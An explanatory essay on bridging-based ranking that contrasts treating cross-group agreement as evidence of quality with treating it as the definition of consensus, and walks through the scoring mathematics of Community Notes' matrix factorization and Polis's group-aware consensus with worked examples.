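# Bridging-based ranking: is agreement between opposed groups evidence of quality or the definition of consensus?

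## What is bridging-based ranking, and what can agreement between opponents mean?

Bridging-based ranking is any method of ordering items, such as posts, comments or policy proposals, that places an item higher when people who usually disagree approve of it. Community Notes and Polis have made the idea widely known. On Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, users write short notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, and X displays a note publicly only if raters with differing viewpoints find it helpful. On Polis, an open-source tool for public consultations, participants vote on each other's statements, and the software can sort the statements by their support across clusters of like-minded voters. The two systems reward much the same pattern of votes, but people treat it as a sign that a note is helpful and accurate on Community Notes, and as a description of what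 a divided group has in common on Polis.

In a hypothetical town of 100 people, 60 Greens and 40 Blues vote on two proposals. Every Green and no Blue approves of banning cars from the center. 36 Greens and 24 Blues, 60 percent of each camp, approve of running buses later at night. Each proposal gets 60 votes, so a majority vote ends in a tie. Engagement-based ranking, the standard method on social media, orders items by how likely each reader is to click, comment or keep watching, which it predicts largely from what similar readers did. It shows a Green reader the car ban first, because everyone like her approved of it and the Blues' opinion isn't counted. A bridging score puts the later buses first for everybody, because they have support in both camps.

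The simplest such score is the lower of the two approval rates, which Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, call max-min agreement. The car ban gets 0 and the late bus 0.6. Polis instead multiplies the rates, which gives 0 and 0.36, the same order. But the two formulas can rank proposals differently. A cycle path approved by 90 percent of Greens and 50 percent of Blues scores higher than the late bus when the rates are multiplied (0.45 against 0.36) and lower when only the lower rate counts (0.5 against 0.6), even though it has 74 votes to the bus's 60. A third formula adds the product of the two disapproval rates to the product of the approval rates. It measures agreement rather than approval, so a proposal that everyone disapproves of gets a perfect 1. In practice the choice of formula may matter less than these invented numbers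 suggest. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) compared the three on Polis data and found that the lower-rate score closely tracked the other two.

### Where the term comes from

Ovadya (2022) introduced the term in *Bridging-Based Ranking*, a report for Harvard's Belfer Center, as a counterpart to engagement-based ranking. He argued that divisive and sensational material attracts attention and that ranking by engagement rewards it with more, so politicians and journalists learn to produce more of it. He thought that showing posts in chronological order would not help much, because it rewards whoever posts most. He defined bridging-based ranking as an algorithm that "rewards behavior that bridges divides", which describes the algorithm's effect but not how to count votes.

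Ovadya and Thorburn (2023), in *Bridging Systems*, extended the idea from social media feeds to consultation software and human facilitators. They called approval from opposing camps "diverse approval" and treated it as one promising signal among several. Usage has since narrowed, and Konya and colleagues note that practitioners most often implement bridging by ranking on diverse approval. "Bridging" can therefore mean either the aim of making division less destructive or a way of scoring items, and an item can score well without serving that aim.

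Bridging-based ranking was in use before it had that name. By 2012, the Australian policy forum YourView was using a version of it that gave higher credibility scores to contributors whose arguments impressed people who disagreed with them. Polis followed in 2014.

### Three readings of a high score

On the evidential reading, when a note or proposal scores well, the agreement across opposed groups is a fallible sign of some further quality, such as accuracy or helpfulness. Partisans have a motive to approve notes that flatter their own side, so when people with opposite motives approve the same note, partisanship is a poor explanation. *Prosocial Media* (Weyl, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes Community Notes in this spirit, as estimating where each rater and note stands on a political spectrum, removing the effect of that position, and so assessing quality in an "objective" sense.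 The paper's quotation marks are apt, because the remaining agreement could reflect anything else that moves raters on both sides, such as accuracy, a polite tone or a mistake they share.

On the definitional reading, agreement across opposed groups is what makes an item the consensus, so there is no further fact for it to get wrong. Weyl and colleagues call Polis's score "largely ad hoc", by contrast with the statistical theory behind Community Notes. That criticism is fair if the score is an estimate but weaker if it is a definition, because choosing between the product and the lower rate then amounts to choosing what "consensus" means. In the imaginary town, the cycle path is the consensus under one formula and the late bus is the consensus under the other, and no survey could show which really is. Fairness or usefulness could still be a reason to prefer one formula. Everyday usage combines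 the two ideas. For example, *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) prompts a language model for the best "consensus/bridging statement", which it explains as "a reasonable middle ground".

Ovadya and Thorburn take a third view, that bridging is a way to reduce destructive division. The goal is to increase mutual understanding and trust across divides so that people can argue, deliberate or cooperate productively. They deny that this means eliminating conflict or moving everyone to the center. Diverse approval, in their account, "does not require (epistemic) agreement", only positive feeling, possibly despite substantial disagreement. So a high score doesn't imply that a statement is true or that everyone agrees with it. It also doesn't guarantee progress toward their goal, since puppy videos win approval from all sides but promoting them may do nothing for political debate.

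Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested whether alternative rankings can serve this aim. They used a browser extension to alter feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US presidential election, randomly assigning 9,386 participants to their ordinary feeds or to one of five alternatives. Across the five alternatives combined, an index of affective polarization (hostility between supporters of opposed parties) fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other narrowed by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, which would undo roughly two and a half years of its long-run rise in the United States.

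The arm closest to diverse approval did not produce a statistically significant fall in hostility on its own. It replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both average Republicans and average Democrats would find valuable, interesting and engaging. One of the two arms that did have a significant effect only added news from credible and ideologically varied outlets. The case for cross-camp approval as a remedy for hostility is therefore rather weak, although the test used predicted approval and not real votes. The experiment also found no effect on news knowledge, which is not a failure for someone who values bridging only as a way of reducing hostility.

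### Evidence of truth, or evidence of what people want

People who treat agreement as evidence may mean that it indicates an item is true or good, or that it indicates the public wants it. In *A Theory of Justice*, John Rawls (1999) contrasts voting in an ideal legislature with buying in a market. Each legislator votes her opinion about which law is most just, so the tally is an estimate of what justice requires. A household that buys bread is pursuing its own ends and gives no opinion about whether the economy is efficient. A "helpful" rating on a note about vaccine doses resembles the legislator's vote. Approval of the late bus is probably more like the purchase, since the voter would like to get home, but it might also express a view about what is good for the town, and the tally does not record which.

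These inferences can fail in different ways. Opposed camps can share a false belief, so a note that everyone approves can still be mistaken. An inference about what the public wants fails when the voters don't represent the public. In 2024, Konya and colleagues ran a process in which more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders arrived at joint statements, including demands to world leaders, each with at least 84 percent agreement on every side. This agreement is strong evidence of what those peacebuilders jointly wanted, but because few Israelis and Palestinians are peacebuilders, it is much weaker evidence of what the two populations want.

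Opponents may also agree on a statement because its wording is vague. ICIP's *Bridging Algorithms as Practical Tools for Depolarisation*, an article from a Catalan peace institute, warns that ranking by diverse approval may lift vague statements to the top. For example, negotiators who cannot agree on how to divide burdens may still agree to divide them "fairly", which leaves the dispute unresolved. The worry is plausible, but the data so far do not support it as a general rule. Across four Polis datasets, *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* found either no correlation between a statement's ambiguity and its bridging score or a negative one. Where participants graded their agreement, more ambiguous statements drew fewer strong endorsements and more mild or neutral responses, with little change in disagreement. Counting only approvals would miss some of this drop in enthusiasm.

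### Rawls's three kinds of procedure

The difference between evidence and definition closely parallels a distinction in Rawls's account of procedural justice. Rawls distinguishes procedures by whether there is an independent standard, meaning a test of the right result that does not depend on the procedure's outcome.

Perfect procedural justice has an independent standard for the right outcome and a procedure sure to meet it. If several people want to divide a cake equally, one of them can cut it and take the last piece. He will cut equal slices to get the largest share he can. Imperfect procedural justice also has an independent standard, but no feasible procedure is sure to meet it. In a criminal trial, which is Rawls's example, the verdict should be guilty if and only if the defendant committed the offense, but a court can follow every rule and still convict an innocent person. Pure procedural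 justice has no independent standard. If people freely make a series of fair bets and nobody cheats, the final distribution of cash is fair whatever it is.

Under the evidential reading, bridging is an imperfect procedure. It would be perfect only if opposed raters never approved of the same error. Under the definitional reading, it is a pure procedure, so whatever meets the threshold is the consensus, provided that the voting and counting were done properly. Bridging as a means of reducing division is also imperfect, but its independent standard is how people regard one another after using the system, and the merits of the item may have little bearing on that.

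Rawls insists that a pure procedure makes its result fair only if someone actually carries it out. A distribution of cash is not fair merely because fair bets *could* have produced it. By the same reasoning, a statement is not a group's consensus merely because a model predicts that the group would approve of it. In practice, software often fills in votes that nobody cast. Konya and colleagues used inferred votes to find promising statements, had a language model redraft them, and then returned the results to participants for a final vote. On the definitional reading, the final vote makes the statements a consensus, but if agreement is only evidence of quality, a good prediction of it may serve almost as well.

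Rawls does not think that majority rule is a pure procedure. Citizens may have a duty to comply with a law that the majority passed, but they need not believe that it is just. He also describes an intermediate case, quasi-pure procedural justice, in which the principles of justice rule out the extremes and leave a range of acceptable policies. Within that range, the majority's decision is "practically authoritative, though not definitive". A consultation could work in the same way, with the organizers excluding some statements in advance and the bridging score deciding among the rest. The organizers would still need a standard other than the votes to decide what to exclude.

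### Telling the readings apart in practice

Designers seldom say which reading they hold, and some switch between readings. Three questions help identify it. Could everyone follow the procedure correctly and still get a wrong result? What would show that this had happened? Who would be allowed to correct it?

| How one takes a high score | Correct procedure, wrong result? | What would show an error | Who may correct it |
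|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of a further quality | Yes | A check that does not rely on the ratings, such as comparing a note with primary sources | Someone with better evidence about the item, given the authority to act on it |
| Definition of the consensus | No | A fault in the process itself: fake accounts, lost votes | Whoever runs the process, by running it again properly |
| Means of reducing division | Yes | Surveys in which trust and hostility fail to improve | Whoever may decide what the ranking should reward |

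The last column is the hardest to fill in. An expert can correctly judge that a note is false without having the right to remove it. Ovadya doesn't trust platforms or politicians to decide what a ranking should reward, and would leave that decision to citizens' assemblies. These are representative samples of the affected population who hear from experts and interested parties before deciding.

The definitional answer to the question about errors also does not easily cover mistakes in how the software groups people into camps. If the grouping method is part of the procedure, a critic has no grounds to object that it drew the camps wrongly. But if that objection can be valid, there are real camps that the software may misidentify, and the supposedly definitional procedure depends on an estimate that can be wrong.

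Ovadya and Thorburn raise a case that challenges all of these views. Some people on the left and some on the right may share a prejudice against a disadvantaged minority, and a statement expressing it could score well with both. Someone who takes agreement as evidence can say that the score is misleading and argue against the prejudice without appealing to votes. Someone who takes agreement as the definition of consensus has to grant that the prejudice is common ground between the two camps. She can still refuse to act on it, or argue that the minority should have counted as a third group, whose disapproval would lower the score. Division between left and right might well decrease while both grow more hostile to the minority. Ovadya and Thorburn call this an undesirable form of bridging and suggest that designers may need to constrain which kinds they promote.

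## How does Community Notes turn ratings into a helpfulness score?

Contributors to Community Notes rate each other's notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and the software records these ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0 in a table with one row per rater and one column per note. Most cells are empty because each person rates only a small share of the notes. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, puts the table's current size at roughly 1.5 million raters by 3 million notes. The software has to reduce each column to a single number, the note's helpfulness score.

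Community Notes began in January 2021 as a small pilot called Birdwatch, which at first passed a note if at least 84 percent of its ratings were helpful. This rule favors whichever side sends more raters, and an organized group can exploit it. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) describes the method that replaced it, which estimates which raters tend to disagree with each other and adjusts the scores accordingly. X publishes the code and the ratings, so outside researchers can refit the model and check how it behaves.

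### The model

The method is matrix factorization, a standard technique in recommender systems, which predict what films or products a person will like. It predicts each rating as a sum of four terms:

predicted rating = global intercept + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

The global intercept is a baseline for how readily raters in general call notes helpful. The rater intercept measures how much more lenient or strict one rater is than that baseline. The rater and the note each have a viewpoint factor, which is a position on a single line with zero in the middle. The product of the two factors raises the predicted rating if the rater and the note are on the same side of zero, and lowers it if they are on opposite sides. The note intercept captures the part of a note's ratings that the other terms leave unexplained, and Community Notes uses it as the note's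 helpfulness score.

For example, suppose the global intercept is 0.3, a rater has average leniency (0), and a note has an intercept of 0.2 and a factor of 0.5. If the rater's factor is 0.8, the predicted rating is 0.3 + 0 + 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.9. For an equally lenient rater with a factor of −0.8, it is 0.1. Community Notes estimates this difference in order to discount it, whereas a recommender system would use it to show the note to the first rater and not to the second.

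The software has no information about anyone's politics. It infers the viewpoint factors from the ratings, so the line represents whatever division best explains who agrees with whom. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) refitted the model on 212.9 million ratings and concluded that the main division is between left and right. Notes about immigration and elections lie far from the middle of the line, in both directions, while notes about scams lie closer to it.

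To find all these numbers at once, the software minimizes a quantity called the loss:

loss = sum of (actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (sum of squared intercepts) + 0.03 × (sum of squared factors)

The first part measures how badly the model predicts the ratings. The other two parts are penalties that pull every intercept and factor toward zero unless the ratings provide enough evidence to move it. This keeps a few ratings from producing an extreme score.

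### Two notes with the same approval

The effect of the viewpoint term is easiest to see with the penalties removed. Suppose the global and rater intercepts are all 0 and every rater has a factor of either +1 or −1. Note C gets 8 helpful ratings from raters at +1 and 2 unhelpful ratings from raters at −1. Note D gets 4 helpful ratings and 1 unhelpful rating from each side. Both have 80 percent approval, so a simple count would score them equally.

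The predicted rating is the note's intercept plus its factor for a rater at +1, and the intercept minus the factor for a rater at −1. The model fits note C perfectly by predicting 1 at +1 and 0 at −1, which makes the note's intercept and factor both 0.5. For note D, the best prediction on each side is 0.8, so its intercept is 0.8 and its factor is 0.

In this simplified case, the intercept is the average of the two sides' approval rates, so each side counts equally however many raters it has. Note C would score the same with eight hundred supporters at +1 as with eight. But a note that one side fully supports scores 0.5 even if everyone on the other side rejects it. An unpenalized intercept would therefore put note C above 0.40, X's cut-off for showing a note. The two formulas from the imaginary town, the lower rate and the product, would both give it a zero.

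### What the penalties do

Wojcik and colleagues penalized intercepts five times as heavily as factors because they were more worried about showing bad notes than about missing good ones. The model therefore attributes ratings to viewpoint as far as it can before attributing them to a note's general appeal.

A third note, note E, shows why the ratio matters. It has 8 helpful ratings from raters at +1 and none from the other side. Any intercept and factor that add up to about 1 would predict these ratings well, so the penalties determine how that total is divided. If the penalties were equal, the total would be split evenly, and with enough ratings from one side the intercept would approach 0.5. Because the penalty on the intercept is five times the penalty on the factor, the factor is five times as large as the intercept, which therefore can't exceed one sixth (about 0.17) however many raters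 from that side find the note helpful. Note E can score higher only if people on the other side also rate it helpful.

The penalty on intercepts also holds down notes that have few ratings. Laprevotte expresses this in a formula:

note intercept = average residual × k / (k + 8.97)

Here k is the number of ratings, and a residual is the actual rating minus the rating predicted from the global intercept, the rater's leniency and the viewpoint factors. The penalty has the same effect as starting every note with about nine extra ratings of zero. Applying it to the three notes, with a factor penalty one fifth as strong, gives the following scores.

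| Note | Helpful ratings from each side | Intercept and factor without penalties | Intercept and factor with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 8 of 8, and 0 of 2 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.25 and 0.55 |
| D | 4 of 5, and 4 of 5 | 0.80 and 0 | 0.42 and 0 |
| E | 8 of 8, and no ratings | No single answer | 0.14 and 0.70 |

Only note D now clears 0.40, by a small margin. A less popular note needs more ratings to reach that score. If 60 percent of each side approves, the note scores 0.32 after ten ratings and 0.41 after twenty.

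With more ratings, note C's intercept could also pass 0.40. It would be just above that with 40 helpful ratings from one side and 10 unhelpful ones from the other. The note would still be blocked, because X's main model also requires a note's factor to be smaller than 0.5 in absolute value, and note C's would be 0.54. So in this example, a high enough intercept doesn't by itself guarantee that the two sides agree.

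Researchers describe the strength of the penalty differently. Andreou and Sirivianos treat it as a fixed 0.15 for each note, which even ten ratings easily outweigh. On their account, note C would score 0.49 and note D 0.79, and only the limit on the factor would prevent note C from being published. On Laprevotte's account, the penalty is 0.15 times the average number of ratings per note, which is now about 60. Laprevotte's account fits better with Andreou and Sirivianos's finding that publication rises steeply with the number of ratings, although X has other rules that also require a certain number of ratings. It would also mean that publication becomes harder whenever the average number of ratings per note rises.

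Laprevotte found that many notes fall short only because they have too few ratings. In a reconstruction of the main model, 529,847 notes met its other conditions. About a third of these had an average residual above 0.40 but too few ratings to reach an intercept of 0.40. Among the notes in that third that were old enough to follow up, 44 percent received no further ratings from established raters after their first day.

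A helpful rating can also lower a note's score. Suppose a lenient rater shares a note's viewpoint, and her leniency and viewpoint alone predict a rating of 0.7. If she rates the note helpful, which counts as 1, her residual is only 0.3. For a note whose intercept is exactly 0.40, this lowers the average, and Laprevotte shows that such a rating can make a borderline note lose its helpful status. If the score is an estimate of some hidden quality, it makes sense to give a predictable rating little weight, but it is not obvious that the rating should count against the note, since she could not have rated it any higher. If ratings are votes, the result is harder to defend, because someone who votes for a note can reasonably expect not to harm it.

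### From a score to a displayed note

In the 2022 version, the software first set aside notes with fewer than five ratings and raters with fewer than ten. It then fitted the model, removed raters with a poor record, and fitted the model again. A note with an intercept of at least 0.40 became "Currently Rated Helpful", which allows it to appear publicly under a post. A note at −0.08 or below became "Currently Rated Not Helpful", and any note in between kept the label "Needs More Ratings". The designers chose these two cut-offs according to how cautious they wanted to be, rather than deriving them from the model.

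Community Notes now runs several versions of the matrix factorization on different parts of the data and reconciles the results (X, 2025). The Core model handles notes whose ratings come mostly from areas where Community Notes is well established, such as the United States, while the Expansion model serves areas where it arrived more recently. Topic models use only the notes and ratings on a particular subject, and skip the step that removes raters because it would leave them with too little data. Andreou and Sirivianos also list models for particular groups of raters, and point out that every model represents viewpoint as a position on a single line.

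The Core model still uses the 0.40 cut-off, together with the limit on a note's factor and a minimum surplus of helpful over unhelpful ratings. In February 2025, X added another way for a note to become "Not Helpful". The rule divides raters by the sign of their factor and requires at least three on each side. Each side's average rating must be at most 0.4, and the mean of the two averages at most 0.3. A note would just meet these conditions if two of five raters on one side and one of five on the other found it helpful. The rule applies bridging to disapproval, since both sides must rate the note poorly. It also splits raters into two groups, whereas Wojcik and colleagues had described their method's ability to bridge viewpoints along a continuous line, without grouping raters, as an advantage.

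X said in March 2025 that it waits at least 30 minutes before showing a note that reaches the helpful cut-off. More ratings can come in during this delay. A second statistical model estimates whether the note is likely to lose its helpful status, using signs such as a sudden burst of ratings, and can extend the delay to 180 minutes. The model can't reject the note, because the matrix factorization determines the final status. That status can keep changing as ratings arrive, until X locks it when the note is two weeks old.

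These safeguards delay notes, and X has been looking for ways to show them sooner. *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) links a new scoring method, which X piloted in November 2025, to criticism that notes appeared too slowly. X calls one such experimental addition the "Gaussian Model", and at first showed the notes the model selected only to a random test group. According to Laprevotte, it entered production on November 10, 2025. It evaluates notes after the Core model has evaluated them and can publish notes with fewer ratings, using its own threshold, which Laprevotte gives as 0.51. X has also experimented with previewing notes that are still gathering ratings but already have strongly positive ones from people with different perspectives.

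Even with all these models, X publishes only about one note in ten.

### Why the intercept is a residual

The note intercept is an average of residuals, which the penalty then pulls toward zero. A high value means that raters liked a note more than their leniency and viewpoints would predict, but it doesn't show why. If the same people gave identical ratings to two notes, and one of the notes contained a false date, both would get the same intercept. The same calculation would work on ratings of jokes, where people would probably call the result "funniness". The name "helpfulness" comes from the question on the rating form, and any stronger claim about what the score measures needs evidence from outside the model.

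Researchers have given the same number different names. Wojcik and colleagues described it as a note's "idiosyncratic 'helpfulness'" beyond what viewpoint and leniency explain. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) calls it perceived helpfulness, while *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) describes the model as separating ideology from "note quality". Perceived helpfulness is close to the question raters answered. Calling the number quality assumes that quality is the main influence on ratings apart from viewpoint and leniency.

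X acknowledges in its documentation that ratings often reflect the post as well as the note. If raters think a post needs no correction, even accurate, well-sourced notes on it may get low scores. A low intercept can therefore result from raters' opinion of the post rather than the quality of the note.

What the model leaves out also affects what the intercept captures. Wojcik and colleagues used a single viewpoint line because a second one barely improved predictions in the pilot, cutting the typical error on ratings withheld from the fit from 0.076 to 0.073. They expected to add more lines as the program grew, but X hasn't done so. In Andreou and Sirivianos's test on 2026 data, a second line reduced the error by 6 percent, and a third barely reduced it further. They think the second line represents trust in institutions, since notes about COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine lie furthest out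 on it. Their evidence that a second division exists is stronger than their evidence that it reflects institutional trust. When they estimated raters' positions from other topics and used them to predict ratings on COVID-19 and Ukraine, a second line improved the predictions a good deal, but it did not clearly match the one they had labeled institutional trust.

This second division is strongly related to which notes X publishes. Andreou and Sirivianos looked at notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided left from right. X published 71.5 percent of those nearest the middle of the second line and 11.7 percent of those furthest from the middle. The current model treats the furthest notes as having less appeal and doesn't record that people at one end of the second line found them helpful. Adding the line to the model wouldn't by itself get these notes published, because their intercepts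 were also low in the two-line version. X would have to decide which divides a note must bridge. Requiring agreement across both would be stricter than the present rule, and accepting agreement across either would be more lenient.

Some apparent findings about notes are partly products of the formula. When Wojcik and colleagues plotted each note's intercept against its factor, the points formed a diamond, with the highest and lowest intercepts near the neutral middle. Jay Baxter, the engineer who originally led the work on the algorithm, discussed this plot in *The Making of Community Notes*, a November 2024 interview in the magazine Asterisk. He said that the algorithm imposes the diamond and that different penalties might produce a star or a curved shape, though he still expected most notes to lack agreement across the divide under any similar method. Because the penalties make it harder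 for a note to combine a large factor with a high intercept, the plot is weak evidence that helpfulness and partisanship rarely go together.

Other reasonable rules would also publish different notes from the same ratings. Laprevotte proposes a rule that, like X's, looks for support from both sides. It would publish a note if the evidence for it is at least as strong, on each side of the divide, as the evidence for five notes that X has already published, with some further safeguards. Applied to 857,256 notes from late 2025 and 2026, this rule would have published 35,945 that X did not, and left out 22,596 that X did. Raters whom X had shown notes at random liked the two sets about equally, with 85.8 and 86.5 percent of their ratings helpful, so these ratings give little reason to prefer one set to the other.

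### Two reasons for requiring agreement

In the Asterisk interview, the designers gave two different justifications for bridging. One was Baxter's, that bridging leads to very accurate notes because people who have disagreed substantially in the past tend to agree that a note is helpful only when it is also very accurate. This is the evidential reading, in which agreement is evidence of accuracy. It rests on an assumption that Baxter states but the mathematics does not include, that accuracy is what usually persuades both sides.

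Baxter also said that the method almost works better on polarizing subjects. Raters who already agree about a topic may approve a note even if its writing or source is a little weak, but when they are divided, one side has a motive to look for faults. If he is right, the same intercept is better evidence of accuracy for a note about immigration than for one about a cryptocurrency scam, although the cut-off is the same for both.

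Keith Coleman, head of product for Community Notes, started from the goal of informing people. If a note is correct but won't inform anyone, he asked, "is there a point in putting it up?" He thought showing it might even do harm, because readers who found it unfair could lose trust in the whole system. On this view, broad acceptance is part of what makes a note worth showing, whether or not it also indicates accuracy.

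This is still not the definitional reading, because Coleman assumes in his question that a note can be correct without winning agreement, so the ratings don't determine what is correct. He also aims to inform people, which gives him an independent standard that a false note would fail even if both sides liked it. In Rawls's terms, bridging is still an imperfect procedure, but its target is now a note that is both correct and widely accepted.

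The two justifications differ most over an accurate note that one side rejects. Baxter's argument about accuracy implies that leaving the note unpublished is a mistake, though perhaps one worth making to keep bad notes out. Coleman's argument implies that it may not be a mistake. Baxter moved toward Coleman's position when the interviewer asked about highly polarized issues. He conceded that there might be a case for showing a note on such issues, but said that without agreement across the divide "there's a limit to its usefulness".

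Coleman's argument depends on raters being similar to other readers, which they may not be. Raters are volunteers, and Laprevotte notes that they usually see a post because it appeared in their feed, so they are likely to already have an opinion about its subject. Many other readers have no firm view. A note on vaccine safety might be useful to an undecided parent even if committed opponents of vaccination rate it unhelpful. Rejection by raters on one side is good evidence that the note won't persuade people like them, but weaker evidence that it won't inform anyone.

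For jokes and satire, Coleman came closer to treating the ratings as decisive. People disagree about whether an obvious joke needs a note, and he said that the team prefers to follow "humanity's preference" instead of deciding itself. This seems reasonable, since it is hard to say what fact about a joke raters could get wrong. But the same intercept and cut-off also apply to a note about vaccine doses, where raters clearly could get a fact wrong.

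From the start, Wojcik and colleagues wanted notes that were "objectively informative", meaning that they improved readers' understanding, and that a broad range of people perceived as helpful. They chose this algorithm because it did best on both measures in their surveys. They recognized that the two aims can conflict, as when people reject a well-sourced note because it sounds combative, or approve a poorly sourced one because it fits what they already believe. The intercept combines these reactions in one number, so a writer whose note scores 0.2 can't tell from the score whether to find a better source or adopt a gentler tone.

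## How does Polis find opinion groups, and what does its score measure?

Polis participants see one short statement at a time, often by another participant, and choose agree, disagree or pass. Unlike Community Notes raters, they aren't asked whether it is accurate or helpful. In 2015, facilitators in Taiwan used Polis to consult the public about regulating Uber. They invited taxi drivers, Uber drivers and passengers, and nearly 2,000 people took part. The software found one group that favored Uber and another that opposed it, and both groups agreed that drivers should have liability insurance. The developers describe the consultation and their method in *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021).

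### From votes to opinion groups

Polis stores the votes in a table with one row per participant and one column per statement. It records agree as 1, disagree as −1 and pass as 0. The groups depend only on how people voted, because Polis does not analyze the wording of the statements.

Most participants vote on only some of the statements, but the next steps require a full table, so Polis fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. If 60 people agreed with it, 20 disagreed and 20 passed, everyone who never saw it gets a vote of 0.4. Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, objects that this attributes attitudes to people who never expressed them. The filled-in votes influence which group a person joins but are not counted in the final score. The software leaves out anyone who has voted fewer than seven times, a cut-off that Small and colleagues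 call "somewhat arbitrary".

Polis also records the author of each statement as agreeing with it. This is usually right, but people sometimes submit a view they don't hold. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, used authors' earlier votes to predict what they thought of their own statements. For 18.5 percent of the statements that allowed a prediction, the author seemed more likely to disagree than agree.

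In the Uber consultation, 98 statements remained after moderation, so each participant's votes formed a list of 98 numbers. Polis uses principal component analysis (PCA) to turn each such list into a position on a flat map. PCA finds the two directions along which participants differ most, and people who vote alike tend to be close together on the map. The averages filled in for missing votes pull people with few votes toward the center, so the software moves them outward. Someone who voted on 25 of 100 statements is placed twice as far from the center as she otherwise would be.

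The first direction mostly reflected attitudes to Uber and captured 22 percent of the variation in votes. The second seemed to reflect attitudes to regulation and captured 6.2 percent. The grouping does not use the remaining 72 percent or so.

K-means clustering then divides the people on the map into a chosen number of groups. It starts with that many center points, assigns each participant to the nearest one, moves each center to the average position of its participants, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Polis tries two, three, four and five groups and picks the number with the best silhouette score, which is high when participants are close to others in their own group and far from everyone else. A new number must score best four times in a row before Polis adopts it, so that the display doesn't keep changing as votes arrive. Polis never tries a single group,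 so this step divides participants even if they hardly disagree.

Grossi doubts that PCA and k-means, both standard tools, suit a democratic purpose. PCA was not designed for yes-or-no votes, and k-means minimizes the total distance between participants and their group's center, which can leave some participants far from that center.

### Group-aware consensus

Once it has the groups, Polis scores each statement as follows:

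group-aware consensus = the product, over all groups, of (agree votes in the group + 1) / (all votes in the group + 2)

Suppose 60 of the 80 voters in one group agree with a statement, and 12 of the 20 in another. The two fractions are 61/82 and 13/22, or about 0.74 and 0.59, and their product is 0.44. Adding 1 to the numerator and 2 to the denominator keeps a handful of votes from producing an extreme estimate, and gives a group that has not voted on the statement a value of one half. The denominator also counts passes, so a pass lowers the score as much as a disagreement does.

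If there were also a third group of eight people who all disagreed, its fraction would be 1/10 and the score would fall to 0.04. The developers intended this. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, a page by the nonprofit that maintains Polis, explains that a small group united in opposition should be able to prevent a high score even if every other group unanimously agrees, to counter the "tyranny of the majority".

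The nonprofit describes the result in different ways. The *Opinion Groups* page on its site says that Polis aims to find points of "common ground or rough consensus", which doesn't imply that the statements are true or wise. Its *Introduction* to the methods makes the more ambitious claim that Polis "both depicts and produces the public will". The result can misrepresent a will that already exists, but there is less for it to get wrong if Polis helps to produce that will. *Criticisms of the Methodology* acknowledges that observers have reasonably asked whether Polis is for surveying a population or for developing consensus, and leaves the question open. Participants can sometimes see results while they are still voting, so a consultation may both survey opinion and help develop consensus.

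### Equal numbers or equal rates?

Remesh, a platform that the United Nations has used for peacebuilding in Libya, scores a statement by its lowest approval rate among the groups. This is the max-min rule that Konya and colleagues used with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. The organizers usually define the groups in advance, so the software doesn't have to find them.

In *The Structure of Bridging*, Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026) show that the two platforms reward different patterns of support. In their example, 100 voters are split into groups of 70 and 30, and 60 of the 100 approve a statement. The table compares two ways to divide those 60 approvers between the groups, leaving out Polis's added votes.

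| Approvers in the group of 70 | Approvers in the group of 30 | Approval rates | Product (Polis) | Minimum (Remesh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 18 | 60% and 60% | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 30 | 30 | 43% and 100% | 0.43 | 0.43 |

The minimum is highest when both groups approve at the same *rate*, while Polis's product is highest when they have the same *number* of approvers. This is because the product is the share of all possible cross-group pairs in which both people approve. There are 42 × 18 = 756 such pairs in the first row and 30 × 30 = 900 in the second. If everyone approved, there would be 2,100, so the products are 0.36 and 0.43.

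Counting pairs makes sense if each pair is a potential link between the camps. But most of the larger group does not approve of the statement in the second row, so calling it the better example of common ground is odd. A formula meant to protect minorities from the majority can favor a statement that the minority strongly supports and most of the majority doesn't.

Because a ranking always puts something first, ranking by the minimum can favor a view that very few people share. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, imagine 100 Republicans and 100 Democrats who each agree within their own party, except that one Republican and one Democrat share a view on a couple of issues. With 1 percent support on each side, the shared view ranks above any view that everyone in one party and no one in the other approves. It is the most "bridging" view, but it hardly represents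 the 200 people.

Some researchers nonetheless use the minimum to define consensus. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) compares ways of choosing a short list of opinions. It scores each opinion by its lowest approval rate across political groups, then takes the highest score on a list as that list's "consensus". A low value means that no opinion on the list has much support in every group.

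*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* found that the product and the minimum usually give similar results on real Polis data with two groups. How the software draws the groups may matter more.

### How settled are the groups?

The Computational Democracy Project says there is no one "right way" to detect opinion groups. It calls k-means old, simple and limited in the patterns it can find, but values it for being predictable and easy to interpret. It also warns that the consensus score can vary significantly depending on the groups.

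The number of groups can change the order of statements even if nobody changes a vote. In the imaginary town from the start, 90 percent of Greens and 50 percent of Blues approve of the cycle path, which gives a product of 0.45. Suppose that 65 percent of each camp approves of a new playground. Its product is 0.42, so it ranks below the cycle path. Now suppose that the software splits the Blues into two groups because they disagree about something else, but both halves vote as before on these two proposals. The cycle path falls to 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.23 and the playground only to 0.27, which puts the playground ahead, because the Blues' opinion now counts twice. Ranking by the minimum would put the playground first in both cases.

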